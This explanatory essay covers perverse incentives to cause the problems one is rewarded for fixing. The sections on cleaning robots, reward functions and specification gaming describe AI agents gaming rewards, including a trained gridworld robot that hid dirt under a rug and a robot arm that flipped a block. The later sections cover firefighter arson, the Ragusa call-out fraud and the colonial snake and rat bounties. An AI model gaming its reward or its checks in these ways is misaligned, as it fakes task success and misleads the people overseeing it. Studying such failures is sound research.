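# Rewards for solving problems that lead agents to cause them

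## Being paid to solve problems one can also cause

Anyone rewarded for solving a problem they can also cause has a reason to cause it. Examples include a contractor who charges per repair and a volunteer who is praised for each rescue. This is one kind of perverse incentive, a reward that encourages the opposite of what its designer wanted. It is popularly called the cobra effect, after a story in which a bounty on snakes led people to breed them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) credits Horst Siebert's 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt* with popularising the term.

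The usual illustration in writing on artificial intelligence is a cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests that an office robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may deliberately create work so that it can get more reward. A similar example had already appeared in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence. The chapter proposed judging a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, then warned in a footnote that a clever machine would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. In a later edition, the machine cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again.

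These are thought experiments, each a sentence or two long in the original. They show that a certain reward makes a certain behaviour profitable, but not how often people or machines behave that way.

### When the incentive exists

The incentive to cause problems arises only if the reward follows their resolution. Payment per fix gives an agent money, praise or score each time a problem ends. The alternative, payment for condition, rewards each period in which the problem is absent. Russell and Norvig's later edition recommends this for the vacuum cleaner, with one point for every clean square at every time step. If the machine dumps dirt on a clean square, it loses a point for each step the dirt lies there, and vacuuming it up again only stops the loss. Payment for condition is weak in that it depends on observing the condition. The office robot, if rewarded for not seeing any messes, might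 close its eyes. Russell and Norvig conceded in 1995 that finding out how clean a floor is takes more trouble than weighing the dirt, which partly explains why people so often reward fixes.

The agent must also be able to influence whether the problem occurs. In an exercise at the end of the 1995 chapter, a vacuum cleaner in a simulated room earns 100 points for each piece of dirt it sucks up, loses 1 point for each action, and loses 1,000 if it switches itself off away from home. The machine is rewarded only for removing dirt, which is harmless here because it can only go forward, turn left, turn right, suck up dirt, or turn off, and none of these actions releases dirt. If it had a sixth action that dropped one piece of dirt, each cycle of dropping and sucking up would lose 2 points and earn 100. The machine could then gain 98 points per cycle for as long as the simulation ran, without leaving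 the floor any cleaner than it was at the start.

An agent can influence whether a problem occurs without fully controlling it. For example, an engineer who leaves a valve half closed cannot be sure that the pump will fail, but makes failure more likely.

Finally, nobody traces the problem to the agent and penalizes it. If the designer of that simulation deducted 100 points for each piece dropped, every cycle would lose 2 points. A deduction of 50 would leave the cycle profitable, so a penalty has to be both large enough and certain enough to remove the gain. In a simulation, the designer can log every drop. Elsewhere, the person who pays usually sees only that a problem occurred and somebody dealt with it, and the agent often knows best what caused it.

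### Causing, neglecting, faking and finding

Paying per fix can raise the number of recorded fixes in several ways, only some of which involve causing problems. For example, a heating engineer might look after the boiler in a block of flats and charge for each repair.

Causing a problem means bringing about a real problem that would not otherwise have occurred at that time. For example, an engineer might loosen a fitting and return two days later to mend the leak. This counts as causing the leak even if the fitting would have failed anyway in five years. Firefighters who set fires and then help to put them out are another example.

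*Neglect* means letting a preventable problem occur or continue because the agent is rewarded only for solving it. For example, the engineer notices a worn pump during a visit and could replace a cheap seal, but leaves the pump alone because a breakdown in January will bring a larger fee.

In *faking*, the engineer reports that a sound heat exchanger is cracked, charges for a new one and fits nothing. The engineer gets credit for fixing a problem that never existed. The residents lose money, but their heating is never interrupted.

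In an honest finding, the engineer discovers and repairs a slow carbon monoxide leak that nobody had suspected. The leak existed before the visit and would have continued without it.

Each of these adds one line to the record of repairs. A landlord who saw only the total could not tell a diligent engineer from a crooked one, and might take a rising count as a sign that the engineer was earning the money. To separate the four cases, the landlord would have to ask whether there was a real problem and whether it would have occurred without the engineer. The answer to both is yes for a leak that was already there, while an invented crack was never a real problem. The answer to both is also yes for neglect, so detecting it requires asking whether the engineer saw the trouble coming and had the means and the duty to stop it. That is harder to establish than sabotage, which at least leaves physical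 evidence such as a loosened fitting.

### Some hard cases

A mechanic who recommends a repair that the car does not need is, by the definitions above, faking a problem. MRUniversity's *Moral Hazard* uses car repair, a stock example in economics teaching, to show how one side of a deal can exploit knowing more than the other. The payment and the customer's ignorance are the same as in sabotage, but the mechanic has not affected the state of the car. If the mechanic damages a sound part while fitting the needless one, and charges for that too, the mechanic has also caused a problem. If the original part is half worn, it may be impossible to say whether a problem exists, because "worn enough to replace" is a judgement that the mechanic makes. Much overselling probably happens in such cases, where a loose standard for what counts as a problem can gradually turn honest finding into faking without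 any single lie.

The case of the doctor is more difficult. A doctor prescribes a drug that relieves a patient's pain but damages the patient's stomach, and then collects a fee for treating the stomach. All the conditions can hold, since the doctor earns a fee for each treatment, the first treatment caused the second complaint, and nobody reduces the doctor's pay for having caused it. Yet most people would not say that the doctor was exploiting anything, because the drug was worth its side effects. This doctor has caused a problem, but not necessarily because of the reward. If the doctor would have chosen the same drug even if treating the stomach paid nothing, the second fee does not explain the first prescription. If a gentler drug was available and the fee led the doctor to choose the harsher one, the incentive affected the prescription, even if the doctor never thought of it that way.

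That test is hard for an outsider to apply to a single patient. Money and Banking's *Moral Hazard*, which recalls the economist Kenneth Arrow's example of health insurance encouraging doctors to overtreat, notes that when people's actions are hard to observe, a poor outcome may reflect bad luck or poor effort. Someone may also have caused the problem in order to be paid for solving it. So an investigator who suspects that the incentive is to blame usually has to look for patterns across many cases, or for a change in behaviour when the payment changes.

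Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. They class this as a negative side effect, meaning harm that the reward function ignores. Suppose the designers now add a reward for mopping up spills. The robot is then in the doctor's position, because it can earn reward for cleaning up a mess it made. It did not start out knocking over vases in order to mop, but steering around them is now less rewarding by comparison.

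People also cause trouble for reasons other than being paid per fix. Grimmelmann (2017), in *Overwhelmed by Mutants*, reprints a story about Burrell Smith from an oral history of the original Macintosh computer. Smith was playing the arcade game Defender against two friends. The player is supposed to protect ten humans from abduction by aliens, and when the last human dies, every alien turns into a fast and aggressive mutant. Smith shot all his own humans at the start, called out "Make a mess, clean it up!" and fought the mutants. He may have lost that game and the next few, but before long he could handle nearly anything the machine produced. What he gained in the story was practice. Fire drills work on the same principle, and a good definition would not condemn them.

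### Moral hazard and Goodhart's law

Moral hazard is one of two older ideas that cover some of the same ground. It began as an insurance term and came into frequent use in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, Parra and Winter (2023) explain that people with insurance take too little care because they bear the whole cost of avoiding an accident but get only part of the benefit. Economists have since stretched the term to almost any contract that leaves some of a party's later conduct unspecified, and in that wide sense it includes the engineer with the loosened fitting. But a restaurant owner who skimps on sprinklers because of a fire policy still loses something in a fire, or at best breaks even, and so has a reason only to be careless. Someone who profits from a problem, as the engineer does, has a reason to cause it. The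 wide sense also requires a contract, which a volunteer who sets a fire for applause may not have, though Parra and Winter admit that this boundary is tenuous.

Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* the discrepancy between the two, and examines what happens to *G* among the options that score highest on *M*. In the weak form of the law, pushing *M* further stops helping; in the strong form, it does harm. Which form applies depends largely on how often very large discrepancies occur. Problem-making fits the strong form, since the count of fixes rises while the thing people care about gets worse, and the dirt-dumping machine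 can make the discrepancy arbitrarily large. But the law also covers cases where the agent creates no problem to solve. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for how much bleach it uses and pours the bleach down the drain.

### How a machine comes to have such an incentive

The robot examples assume reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries things out and behaviour that earns a higher numerical score becomes more likely. The designers write a reward function, the rule that turns what happens in training into a score, but do not spell out how to do the task. In a simple example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a robot gets 1 point for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, so cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 4. Training is divided into episodes, each a single attempt that runs from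 a starting state to the point where scoring ends.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, reproduced the whole process on a very small scale. A simulated robot was placed on a five-by-five grid with dirt on four squares and a disposal bin on another. It could move in four directions, vacuum, or lay a rug over dirt. It trained for 500 episodes of 40 steps each, acting at random at first and then mostly taking the action its network predicted would bring the most reward. Osei wanted the robot to put the dirt in the bin, but the reward came mainly from a sensor that counted the squares that did not look dirty. After training, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, having laid the rug twice and delivered no dirt to the bin.

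Making messes in order to be rewarded for cleaning them is a form of specification gaming, also called reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compare it to a student who copies homework to get the right answers. In one of the roughly 60 cases they had collected, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. Similarly, a reward function that counts cleaned messes gives a robot as much reward for cleaning a mess it made as for cleaning any other.

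Osei's robot concealed a problem, which differs from the engineer's four courses of action because the dirt was real and stayed where it was. The robot had no way to make dirt, and it would have had no reason to. Its reward was for the *change* in the number of clean-looking squares, so it would have lost a point by dropping dirt and only regained that point by vacuuming it up. The rule removed the incentive to make messes but not the incentive to hide them. This was a single trained robot on a single layout, which Osei designed to contain the loophole, so the result is weak evidence of how often such things happen elsewhere. It does show that an agent can find a loophole without anyone pointing it out.

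The system also does not have to form a plan, because training strengthens whatever behavior tends to come before a high score. A robot that accidentally knocks over a bucket and then scores for mopping the floor may, after enough episodes, knock over buckets routinely, provided that the spill and the mopping happen in the same episode. It learns this more readily when the trick is easy to find by chance. Osei notes that random exploration reaches the rug in a single action, whereas proper disposal takes several: find the dirt, pick it up, find the bin, and drop it in. For a vacuum cleaner that can drop dirt where it stands, the rewarded loop takes only two actions.

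## Firefighters who set fires, and guards and nurses who stage rescues

Like the vacuum cleaner that can drop dirt, firefighters can cause the problem they are rewarded for solving, and a small number have done so. The U.S. Fire Administration's report *Firefighter Arson* (2003) collects several dozen cases and summarises what the FBI had learned about the offenders.

In the early 1990s, the FBI's centre for the analysis of violent crime reviewed 25 cases from seven US states and one Canadian province, in which 75 firefighters were responsible for 182 fires. Offenders had typically belonged to their department for less than three years. They tended to begin with rubbish bins and brush, and some moved on to vehicles, empty buildings and occasionally homes. Excitement was the most common motive, especially among young firefighters who were eager to use their training and wanted colleagues and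 neighbours to see them as heroes.

These are solved cases, so they probably include too few people who set one fire and told nobody. The averages also combine lone offenders with groups. The FBI found that most firefighter arsonists work alone, yet the 25 cases involved 75 people, or three per case. If 13 of the cases had a single offender, the other 12 averaged about five. The group cases often came out of programmes for apprentices and teenagers.

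The Fire Administration considers the wish to look like a hero one of the main motives in these cases. One firefighter in North Carolina would set fire to an occupied house, then come back and rescue the family. The reward can also be a place in the department rather than public acclaim. In a case that Tennessee investigators worked on in late 1998, a former volunteer near Chattanooga wanted to rejoin his department, but the chief was resisting. He and six other volunteers agreed to burn a vacant house so that he could report the fire and regain the chief's confidence. The fire trapped him inside and killed him. Five of the others pleaded guilty to arson and aggravated burglary, and most of them received ten-year sentences. The sixth admitted being an accessory.

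The chief had promised the former volunteer nothing, but the man expected to rise in the chief's opinion by spotting a fire, which gave him a reason to want one. His helpers had less to gain from his return. Residents later complained that men with hundreds of hours of training were "so bored they had to set fire to a house".

Boredom also comes up in the case of seven firefighters in St. Tammany Parish, Louisiana, who pleaded guilty in 2002. Investigators said the group had burned eight abandoned homes and set several forest fires, returning to their stations each time to wait for the call. A 19-year-old in North Carolina, who had called in every fire he was charged with setting, explained, "I just like to put the fire out." For people like these, the reward is the work itself, not something an employer gives them. Like a fee, it depends on there being a fire. Changing how a department pays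 its members would do little to remove this incentive, because a volunteer on a fixed allowance can be as bored as one on an hourly rate.

Some firefighters set fires for reasons unrelated to fighting them. A Memphis firefighter burned his house in 2000 to hide the murder of his wife, and the FBI came across a demoralised group who set fires to get back at their chief. Motives can also be mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Volunteer firefighter in northern Montco intentionally set fires he later fought* (2026) reports that, according to a police affidavit, a volunteer in Franconia Township, Pennsylvania, admitted setting three fires over two days in May 2026 and responding to two of them with his company. He also told police that he lit one of the three, at a garage, as revenge on a former boss who lived on the property. A volunteer is likely to be called to any fire he sets near home, so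 his response is weak evidence that he set it in order to respond.

### Fires set for pay

Firefighters who set fires for money come closest to literally being paid for each problem they fix. James King, a seasonal firefighter with the US Forest Service, pleaded guilty in 2001 to setting two fires in a national forest in San Diego County. He admitted setting one because he wanted "a little extra pay", and reportedly set the other to see how fast it would spread. A judge gave him 30 months in prison and ordered him to repay $101,747.

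The money an offender stands to gain is usually tiny compared with the damage. In the summer of 2002, prosecutors charged a part-time firefighter in Arizona with lighting dry grass, hoping to be called out to fight the fire at $8 an hour. A week of twelve-hour days at that rate comes to $672. The fire merged with another, burned more than 465,000 acres and at least 423 homes, and cost over $10 million to control. The Fire Administration described the case while it was still an allegation. *Crossing the line from firefighter to arsonist*, a later article on the trade website FireRescue1, states as fact that he set the fire and adds that he was in financial difficulty.

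The Seaside Gazette's *Starts Fire in Hope of Job* (2025) reports a similar case in Spain, where a man confessed to starting a forest fire in the province of Ávila on 28 July 2025. A firefighter died in the fire, which burned more than 2,200 hectares according to Orain's *More than half of forest fires are intentional* (2025). The man had worked for a forest-fire agency before and hoped that it would call him up. Neither he nor the Arizona firefighter could be sure that a fire would get him hired, but a better chance of work may be enough motive for someone without a job.

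The clearest example of payment per fix comes from Italy. Polizia di Stato's *Operazione "Efesto"* (August 2017), a statement by the Italian national police, concerns 15 volunteers at the fire station of Santa Croce Camerina, in the Sicilian province of Ragusa. The volunteers earned money only when they went out on a call, at a rate of 10 euros an hour according to The Local's *Italian volunteer firemen accused of starting fires to collect bonuses* (2017). All 15 worked the same shift, one of four at the station. That shift went out 120 times, while another went out 40 times.

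Police found that between 2013 and 2015 the crew generated call-outs by phoning the emergency number themselves, getting relatives and friends to phone, and setting fire to bins and land, usually with fireworks. Stray animals were useful for false reports because nobody would expect the crew to have used water, and the animal might have wandered off before anyone could check. Setting a real fire was riskier but could pay more, since a bigger fire took longer to put out. The shift leader would drive away from the station, light a fire or make a false call, then return and wait for the control room to send the nearest crew. When he could not claim for repairing the fire engines, because repairs did not count as a rescue, he talked of setting off a bomb.

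The same payment rule thus led one crew both to fake problems and to cause them. Faking a problem took only a phone call, but it left a trail on the call-out sheets, where the same callers' names kept recurring and the same phone numbers appeared beside different names. The fire service reported the irregularities to the police in May 2015. Investigators then put GPS trackers on the engines and the men's own cars. Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa*, a shorter statement issued on the same day, reports that the trackers placed the leader at the scene of fires a few minutes before the emergency call. Nearly all the men admitted their part. By the time of the announcement, the police were investigating all 15 for fraud and some for arson, and the leader was under house arrest.

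### How often firefighters do this

The most widely quoted American figure comes from the National Volunteer Fire Council (NVFC), which represents volunteer departments. The summary of its *Report on the Firefighter Arson Problem* (2015) gives over 100 arrests of firefighters for arson each year. NVFC's web page *Firefighter Arson* says only that there are "likely" over 100, based on the number of media reports. With more than a million firefighters, that is roughly one arrest a year for every 10,000. FireRescue1's *6 ways to reduce firefighter-set fires* reports that Matt Hinds-Aldrich, a fire scientist who had studied the problem for eight years, also put the figure at about 100. The earliest case he found was in 1853.

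An arrest figure built from news stories can be too high or too low. It misses firefighters who were never caught and arrests that no newspaper covered, and it includes people whom a court later cleared. It also counts people rather than fires, and in the FBI's cases those numbers differed by more than a factor of two. The figure is now more than a decade old. Recent cases, such as those in Ávila and Pennsylvania, show that the crime continues but not how common it is.

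A better count would be hard to make. The Fire Administration names three national systems that collect data on arson, and none of them separates out fires set by firefighters. Such a record could include a case only after a confession or a guilty verdict, which may take years. In 1994 the NVFC surveyed fire chiefs, firefighters and fire marshals in every state. It got 85 percent of the surveys back, but most states could not supply accurate numbers. Chiefs also have reasons to keep quiet, because an accusation disrupts the department and a false one could ruin a colleague. The Fire Administration's closing estimate should not carry much weight, because its figures don't add up. The agency praises the 99.9 percent of firefighters who obey the law and condemns the 0.01 percent who endanger them, which leaves 0.09 percent unaccounted for.

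A retired Forest Service administrator estimated that firefighters deliberately start 10 to 20 wildfires a year. People caused about 102,000 wildfires a year in that period, by accident or on purpose, so even 20 would be about one in 5,000 of them.

Strike Force Tronto, a police operation in New South Wales, investigated about 1,500 suspicious fires between 2001 and 2004 and charged 50 people, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology. Eleven of them were volunteer firefighters from a rural fire service with 69,000 members. That is a low rate, about 16 in every 100,000 members over the whole period. But volunteers made up more than a fifth of those charged, though they were only about 1% of the state's population of over six million.

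The comparison is rough because volunteer firefighters live where the bush burns, many of them are men, and their attendance at fires leaves records that help detectives. Those differences would raise their share of the charges even if firefighting itself had no effect. They may not explain all of a twentyfold excess, though, and it suggests that firefighters can be common among arsonists even if few firefighters are arsonists.

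### What South Carolina's falling arrests can show

The only striking claim that a programme reduced firefighter arson comes from South Carolina. The state's Forestry Commission began investigating the problem in 1993 and found that police had charged at least 33 fire department volunteers. The number was 47 in 1994, and arrests of firefighters fell to 30 in 1995. In 1996 the Commission held a statewide teleconference on the subject, after which the state's arson investigators offered awareness training to any department that asked for it. Arrests fell to 3 that year, and the Fire Administration reports that the programmes "have been hailed as an outstanding success".

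The dates do not support that much praise. Arrests had already fallen by 17, more than a third, before the teleconference. The teleconference could have contributed only to the part of the later fall, from 30 to 3, that came after it. The state's later measures cannot have helped either, because the Commission received the project to design a screening questionnaire in 1997, and the law requiring firefighters to register and new recruits to undergo background checks passed in 2001.

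Fear of being caught may have mattered more, and could explain a drop from 1994 onwards. The Commission was publicising the problem and drawing up a profile of offenders in 1993 and 1994, and the arrests would have been news in every fire station in the state. The drop could also reflect how the cases came about. Many South Carolina cases involved several firefighters from one department, so a single investigation could add half a dozen names to one year's total, and the next year's total could be lower without any change in behaviour. A first serious search also tends to uncover several years of past crimes, and once police have made those arrests the count falls back to the current rate.

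The early figures may not be annual. When the Commission started looking, it found that police "had been" charging volunteers, which could describe a total over several years, and it then reported that the number "had climbed" to 47. If 47 was a running total, it can't be compared directly with the 3 arrests in 1996.

Arrests also fall when police stop looking or chiefs stop reporting, so a count of suspicious fires near the departments concerned would be more convincing than a count of arrests. Figures from a neighbouring state that had no programme, or from South Carolina after 1996, would also help. The Fire Administration gives none of these, so the teleconference may have worked or may have had no effect.

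### Does the job create the offender or attract them?

There are two broad explanations for why some firefighters set fires. The job may give an ordinary recruit a new reason and opportunity to do so, or it may attract people who were already inclined to set fires or crave attention. If the job creates offenders, a fire department should change what it rewards and watch for suspicious patterns, but if it attracts them, the department should screen them out during recruitment.

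The older literature mostly explained firefighter arson by personality. FireRescue1's article on motives cites a 1951 study of arsonists by Nolan Lewis and Helen Yarnell, who described the firefighters among them as "little men with grandiose social ambitions". The profiles that the FBI and South Carolina each drew up in the 1990s closely agree, describing a white man aged about 17 to 26 with a poor relationship with his father, an unstable home, a low-paid job and a fascination with the fire service or the excitement it offers. Another FireRescue1 article still describes such fires as "very much a psychological problem" that often escapes detection at first.

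Hinds-Aldrich is sceptical of the profiles, arguing that the FBI based its version on too small a sample and on the average suspect, so it misses many offenders and fits many firefighters who never set a fire. He adds that many offenders reported no inclination to set fires until they joined a department. The International Association of Fire Chiefs says the same of most offenders and concludes that background checks alone may not be enough. The short service of the FBI's offenders and the number who acted in groups also suggest that the inclination developed in the department. A station's culture is a likelier explanation for the groups than seven men having the same disorder.

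That evidence is weaker than it first seems. Someone who joins for the thrill of emergencies may never have set a fire, yet be far more likely than other recruits to start setting them, and would appear in the records as having had no inclination before joining. Offenders also have reasons to blame the job, and departments turn away applicants with a known history of arson, so those who get in will mostly have a clean past. Recruits also tend to be young, which further complicates the evidence.

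The Ragusa case comes closer to testing these explanations. All four shifts were paid under the same rule, but the police accused members of only one, so the pay alone cannot explain the scheme. Yet the other crews knew that this shift was earning more, and while some of the men resented it, others wanted to join. A crooked shift leader may have started the scheme, but the money was attracting others to it. On this evidence, the explanations work together. Everyone had the incentive, a few people responded first, and their success made the temptation stronger for their colleagues.

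Reformers often ask for both remedies at once. In 2017 another Italian volunteer, near Pavia, confessed in a similar case, in which the fraud charge concerned modest call-out pay. A press report reproduced by the Italian firefighters' union CONAPO (2017) quotes the union's general secretary, Antonio Brizzi, who wanted more careful psychological selection of volunteers and an end to any payment for them. Ending payment would remove the motive in Ragusa, but not in Louisiana or North Carolina, where firefighters set fires out of boredom and for the pleasure of the work.

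### What screening would cost

Selecting applicants is difficult whichever psychological theory is true. South Carolina's screening questionnaire has 40 questions, each scored from 1 to 4, for a total of 40 to 160. A score of 120 or more indicates a close match with the profile of a firefighter arsonist, and a score of 80 or less indicates no significant match. The questions cover topics such as the applicant's self-esteem, income and relationship with each parent. The designers did not intend the questionnaire to be a reason to accept or reject anyone, and the arithmetic supports their position.

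Suppose, generously, that a test identified 90 percent of the firefighters who would set a fire in the coming year and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the rest. With 100 future offenders among a million firefighters, it would flag 90 of them and about 50,000 innocent people, so only about one in 550 of those flagged would be an offender. If the true number of offenders were ten times the number of arrests, about one in 56 would be. A department that turned away everyone the test flagged would lose a lot of good recruits, and many rural departments already struggle to find enough.

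Heroic behaviour is also an unreliable sign of arson. The Fire Administration notes that an offender may be the first to call in a fire, the first to arrive and one of the most enthusiastic members of the crew, but a keen volunteer who lives near the station may well be all of these things. The report also mentions a 17-year-old trainee in Massachusetts whom police arrested for a string of fires soon after he was hailed as a hero for rescuing his grandmother from a different burning building. The report does not say that he set the fire he rescued her from, and the later arrest does not prove it.

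Evidence that ties a person to a particular fire is much more useful. James King's colleagues noticed his "huge smile" on the way to a blaze, but many young firefighters might have one. They also noticed that he insisted there was a fire when nobody else at the station could see or smell smoke, and then led the crew straight to it, which would be hard for an innocent person to do. Investigators watched him for five weeks before his arrest. The IAFC recommends that departments look for such evidence systematically, by establishing the cause of every fire and comparing dates, times and places with the record of who was on the scene. Hinds-Aldrich also suggests replaying the emergency calls.

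### Guards and nurses

Security guards and nurses have the same opportunity. A guard could plant a suspicious package and then win praise for finding it. A nurse could give a patient a drug that stops the heart and then win colleagues' admiration by leading the resuscitation. The firefighter figures cannot be used to estimate how often guards or nurses do this, because pay, supervision and the risk of being caught differ between the jobs. The comparison does help show what an investigator should look for.

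A guard often works alone and may be the only witness to the discovery. The closest parallel in the fire service is John Orr, the chief arson investigator of Glendale, California. A federal grand jury indicted Orr in 1991 over fires in stores, and a jury later convicted him of setting a home-improvement store fire that killed four people. Orr had written a novel about a firefighter who was an arsonist, and told publishers it was based on a real case. Officials believe they might never have caught him without a fingerprint on a partly burned device, which they matched after searching almost 1.2 million prints. The Fire Administration does not say why Orr did it, so the case is better evidence of opportunity than of a wish to be a hero. It does show how being trusted to explain a problem can protect the person who caused it.

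On a hospital ward, by contrast, there are usually witnesses, but emergencies also happen without anyone causing them. A cardiac arrest in a very sick patient is less suspicious than a midnight fire in an empty barn, so suspicion would probably have to start from numbers, as it did in Ragusa. But a nurse can have a high count by chance. If each of 1,000 nurses could expect to be present at four cardiac arrests a year, and these occurred at random, about eight would be present at ten or more. A nurse who works nights or looks after the sickest patients would also have a high count for innocent reasons. An investigator who started with the highest count and then looked for a heroic personality to match it could easily accuse the wrong person.

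The gap in Ragusa, 120 call-outs against 40, was too wide for chance, but it could have had an innocent cause, such as a shift that covered busier hours. The police therefore also examined the telephone records and the GPS trackers. For a nurse, the equivalent evidence would be a blood sample containing a drug that no doctor had prescribed.

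## Payments that produced more snakes, rats, waste gas and grid congestion

The fire service in Ragusa paid the volunteers at one station for each call-out. A public bounty is a similar payment, but anyone who catches and kills a pest can collect it, including people who breed the pests themselves.

### The cobra story

In the usual version of the story behind the cobra effect, British officials in colonial Delhi offered money for dead cobras, and residents started breeding cobras to collect it. When the officials found out and cancelled the reward, the breeders released their now worthless snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before. The finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told it this way in 2012 on the economics podcast Freakonomics. According to Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024), economists and business writers spread the story after Horst Siebert named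 the effect in a 2001 book.

The suspicion is much older than the book. Mark Twain joked in his autobiography that a bounty was the best way to increase the number of snakes in India. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an archival search by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, traces the rumour to Madras in 1873, rather than to Delhi.

A minister reported 14,529 deaths from snakebite in India in 1869, according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province covering much of southern India, began paying two annas, or threepence, for every venomous snake killed. People claimed for 74 snakes that March. In March 1873 they claimed for 425,057, and over the full year for more than 1.25 million, which cost the government £15,728. On 28 May 1873 the government halved the reward and restricted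 it to cobras. That September a British newspaper reported an allegation that some people had been breeding cobras for the money. Its correspondent doubted this because the province had so much uncultivated scrub that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited.

Venomous snakes grow slowly, so breeding is a poor explanation for a rise from 74 snakes a month to 425,057 in a year. There could have been enough wild snakes to account for it. The doctor who ran the rewards in nearby Bangalore estimated that there were about 1,000 cobras per square mile there. Even at a tenth of that density, 1.25 million snakes would occupy 12,500 square miles, less than a tenth of the Presidency. Cost is also enough to explain the cut in the reward, because March 1873 alone accounted for a third of the year's bill.

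In 1876 a Yorkshire newspaper repeated an insinuation that Bengalis had bred nine-tenths of the cobras for which they claimed rewards. People in Bengal had killed 82,391 cobras the year before, so this would have meant breeding about 74,000. In 1877 the government of Bombay argued against raising its rewards because this would "put a premium on breeding them". The officials were making the cobra effect argument 124 years before Siebert's book, but as a prediction, and they cited no case of anyone breeding snakes. The prediction may have led to more deaths if it kept a useful reward too low. In the same document, the officials noted that snakebite killed far more people than all other animals did.

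Ten years later the Bombay government asked the province's natural history society whether the rumours were true. Its secretary, Phipson, replied in a letter printed in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* that breeding was "highly improbable". As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity, and two of the other local species would have needed a carefully built snake house. He thought the rumours came from forest people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn the reward. Some people may also have kept pregnant vipers for a short time and claimed for the young. Phipson saw little harm in either practice. Most of the eggs would have hatched in the wild anyway, so killing the hatchlings removed snakes that people would otherwise have met.

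The Society overstates this letter by presenting it as an expert investigation. Phipson gave an opinion and reported no visit to a village. The Society also leaves out a comment the journal printed after the letter, noting that district officers often mentioned such rumours and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better". Nobody seems to have followed this up.

Sir Joseph Fayrer, the leading British authority on snakebite, also dismissed the rumour. He wrote in 1891 that it would never pay to breed venomous snakes, given the time they take to mature. His keen support for rewards lends the argument weight, but it also gave him a motive to play down an objection to them. The argument is more convincing for provinces where the reward was low. Fayrer's 1878 table lists rewards of one anna in Madras and two rupees, or 32 annas, in the North-West Provinces. Two annas was about a day's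 wage in Bengal, so two rupees might have been worth 16 days' work. At that price, hatching a clutch of eggs would have been well worthwhile. Still, carrying dead snakes across a border was an easier way to exploit the system than rearing live ones. Hyderabad, which bordered Madras, paid at least eight annas a snake, so a catcher could have earned at least eight times the Madras reward for a cobra by taking it there.

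The belief persisted despite what the experts had said. Hansard (1907) records a question from an MP named Rees, who took it as fact that the rewards encouraged professional snake charmers to breed venomous snakes. Morley, the minister responsible for India, neither accepted nor denied this. He saw no need to interfere, since spending on snake rewards throughout India did not usually exceed £200 a year, about an eightieth of what Madras alone had spent in 1872–73.

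The evidence for cobra breeding therefore consists of rumours and a prediction. The Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. The reports it quotes do not mention Delhi or breeders releasing their snakes, which is how the reward leaves the city worse off in the story. The economist Bibek Debroy, in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails*, also found nothing to suggest that the events took place.

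The lack of records is some evidence against the story, because officials counted dead snakes by district and discussed the rumour for decades. They also recorded frauds in earlier wildlife bounties, in which their own staff had falsified returns and paid inflated claims. A large breeding business would probably have left some trace, but a few villagers might have reared a few snakes without leaving any. The Society wants economists to drop the term "cobra effect", which it regards as a slur on Indians, and "perverse incentive" conveys the idea without the doubtful history.

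### Hanoi's rat tails

The evidence from Hanoi is much better. The historian Michael Vann found the case by chance in 1995, when he requested a file on the destruction of animals in the city from the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that the file held about 100 identical forms, dated April to July 1902, that recorded the number of rats killed each day in two districts.

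The French had recently built sewers beneath their new quarter of the city. Brown rats thrived in the sewers and sometimes climbed up the pipes and out of the toilets. Scientists had just shown that rat fleas spread bubonic plague, which was moving through southern China, so the authorities hired Vietnamese workers to go down and kill the rats. The daily count of kills started in the hundreds, reached 7,442 on 19 May and peaked at 20,114 on 12 June. It then fell to a few dozen and finally to zero, with no explanation in the file.

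After the sewer workers went on strike, the city offered the public a bounty on rats. According to *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), it asked for only the tails because officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall. The Week gives the rate as one cent a tail. Thousands of tails came in, and for about three months the scheme seemed to be working. Then officials noticed live rats without tails just outside Hanoi. They found that people in suburban villages were farming rats and smugglers were bringing them in from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

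These were three different schemes. A catcher who cut off a rat's tail and let the animal go was faking a kill, much as the simulated robot hid dirt under a rug. The city paid a cent and had as many rats as before, at least until the survivor bred. Smugglers brought in rats from the countryside. If they brought only dead rats or tails, Hanoi wasted money on pest control elsewhere but did not endanger its residents' health. Live rats could escape and add to the city's problem. Only the farmers, who bred new rats, were fully causing the problem the bounty was meant to solve.

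Farming was also the most profitable in the long run. Debroy says a pair of rats breeds five times a year and has seven to 14 young each time. That comes to 35 to 70 tails a year, at one cent each, before any of the young have bred. A catcher who released a tailless rat into the sewers gained much less from its offspring, because any of thousands of other people might catch them, while a farmer who kept rats in a cage could collect every tail. Rats are cheap to feed on scraps and mature in a few months, so Fayrer's objection about snakes does not apply to them.

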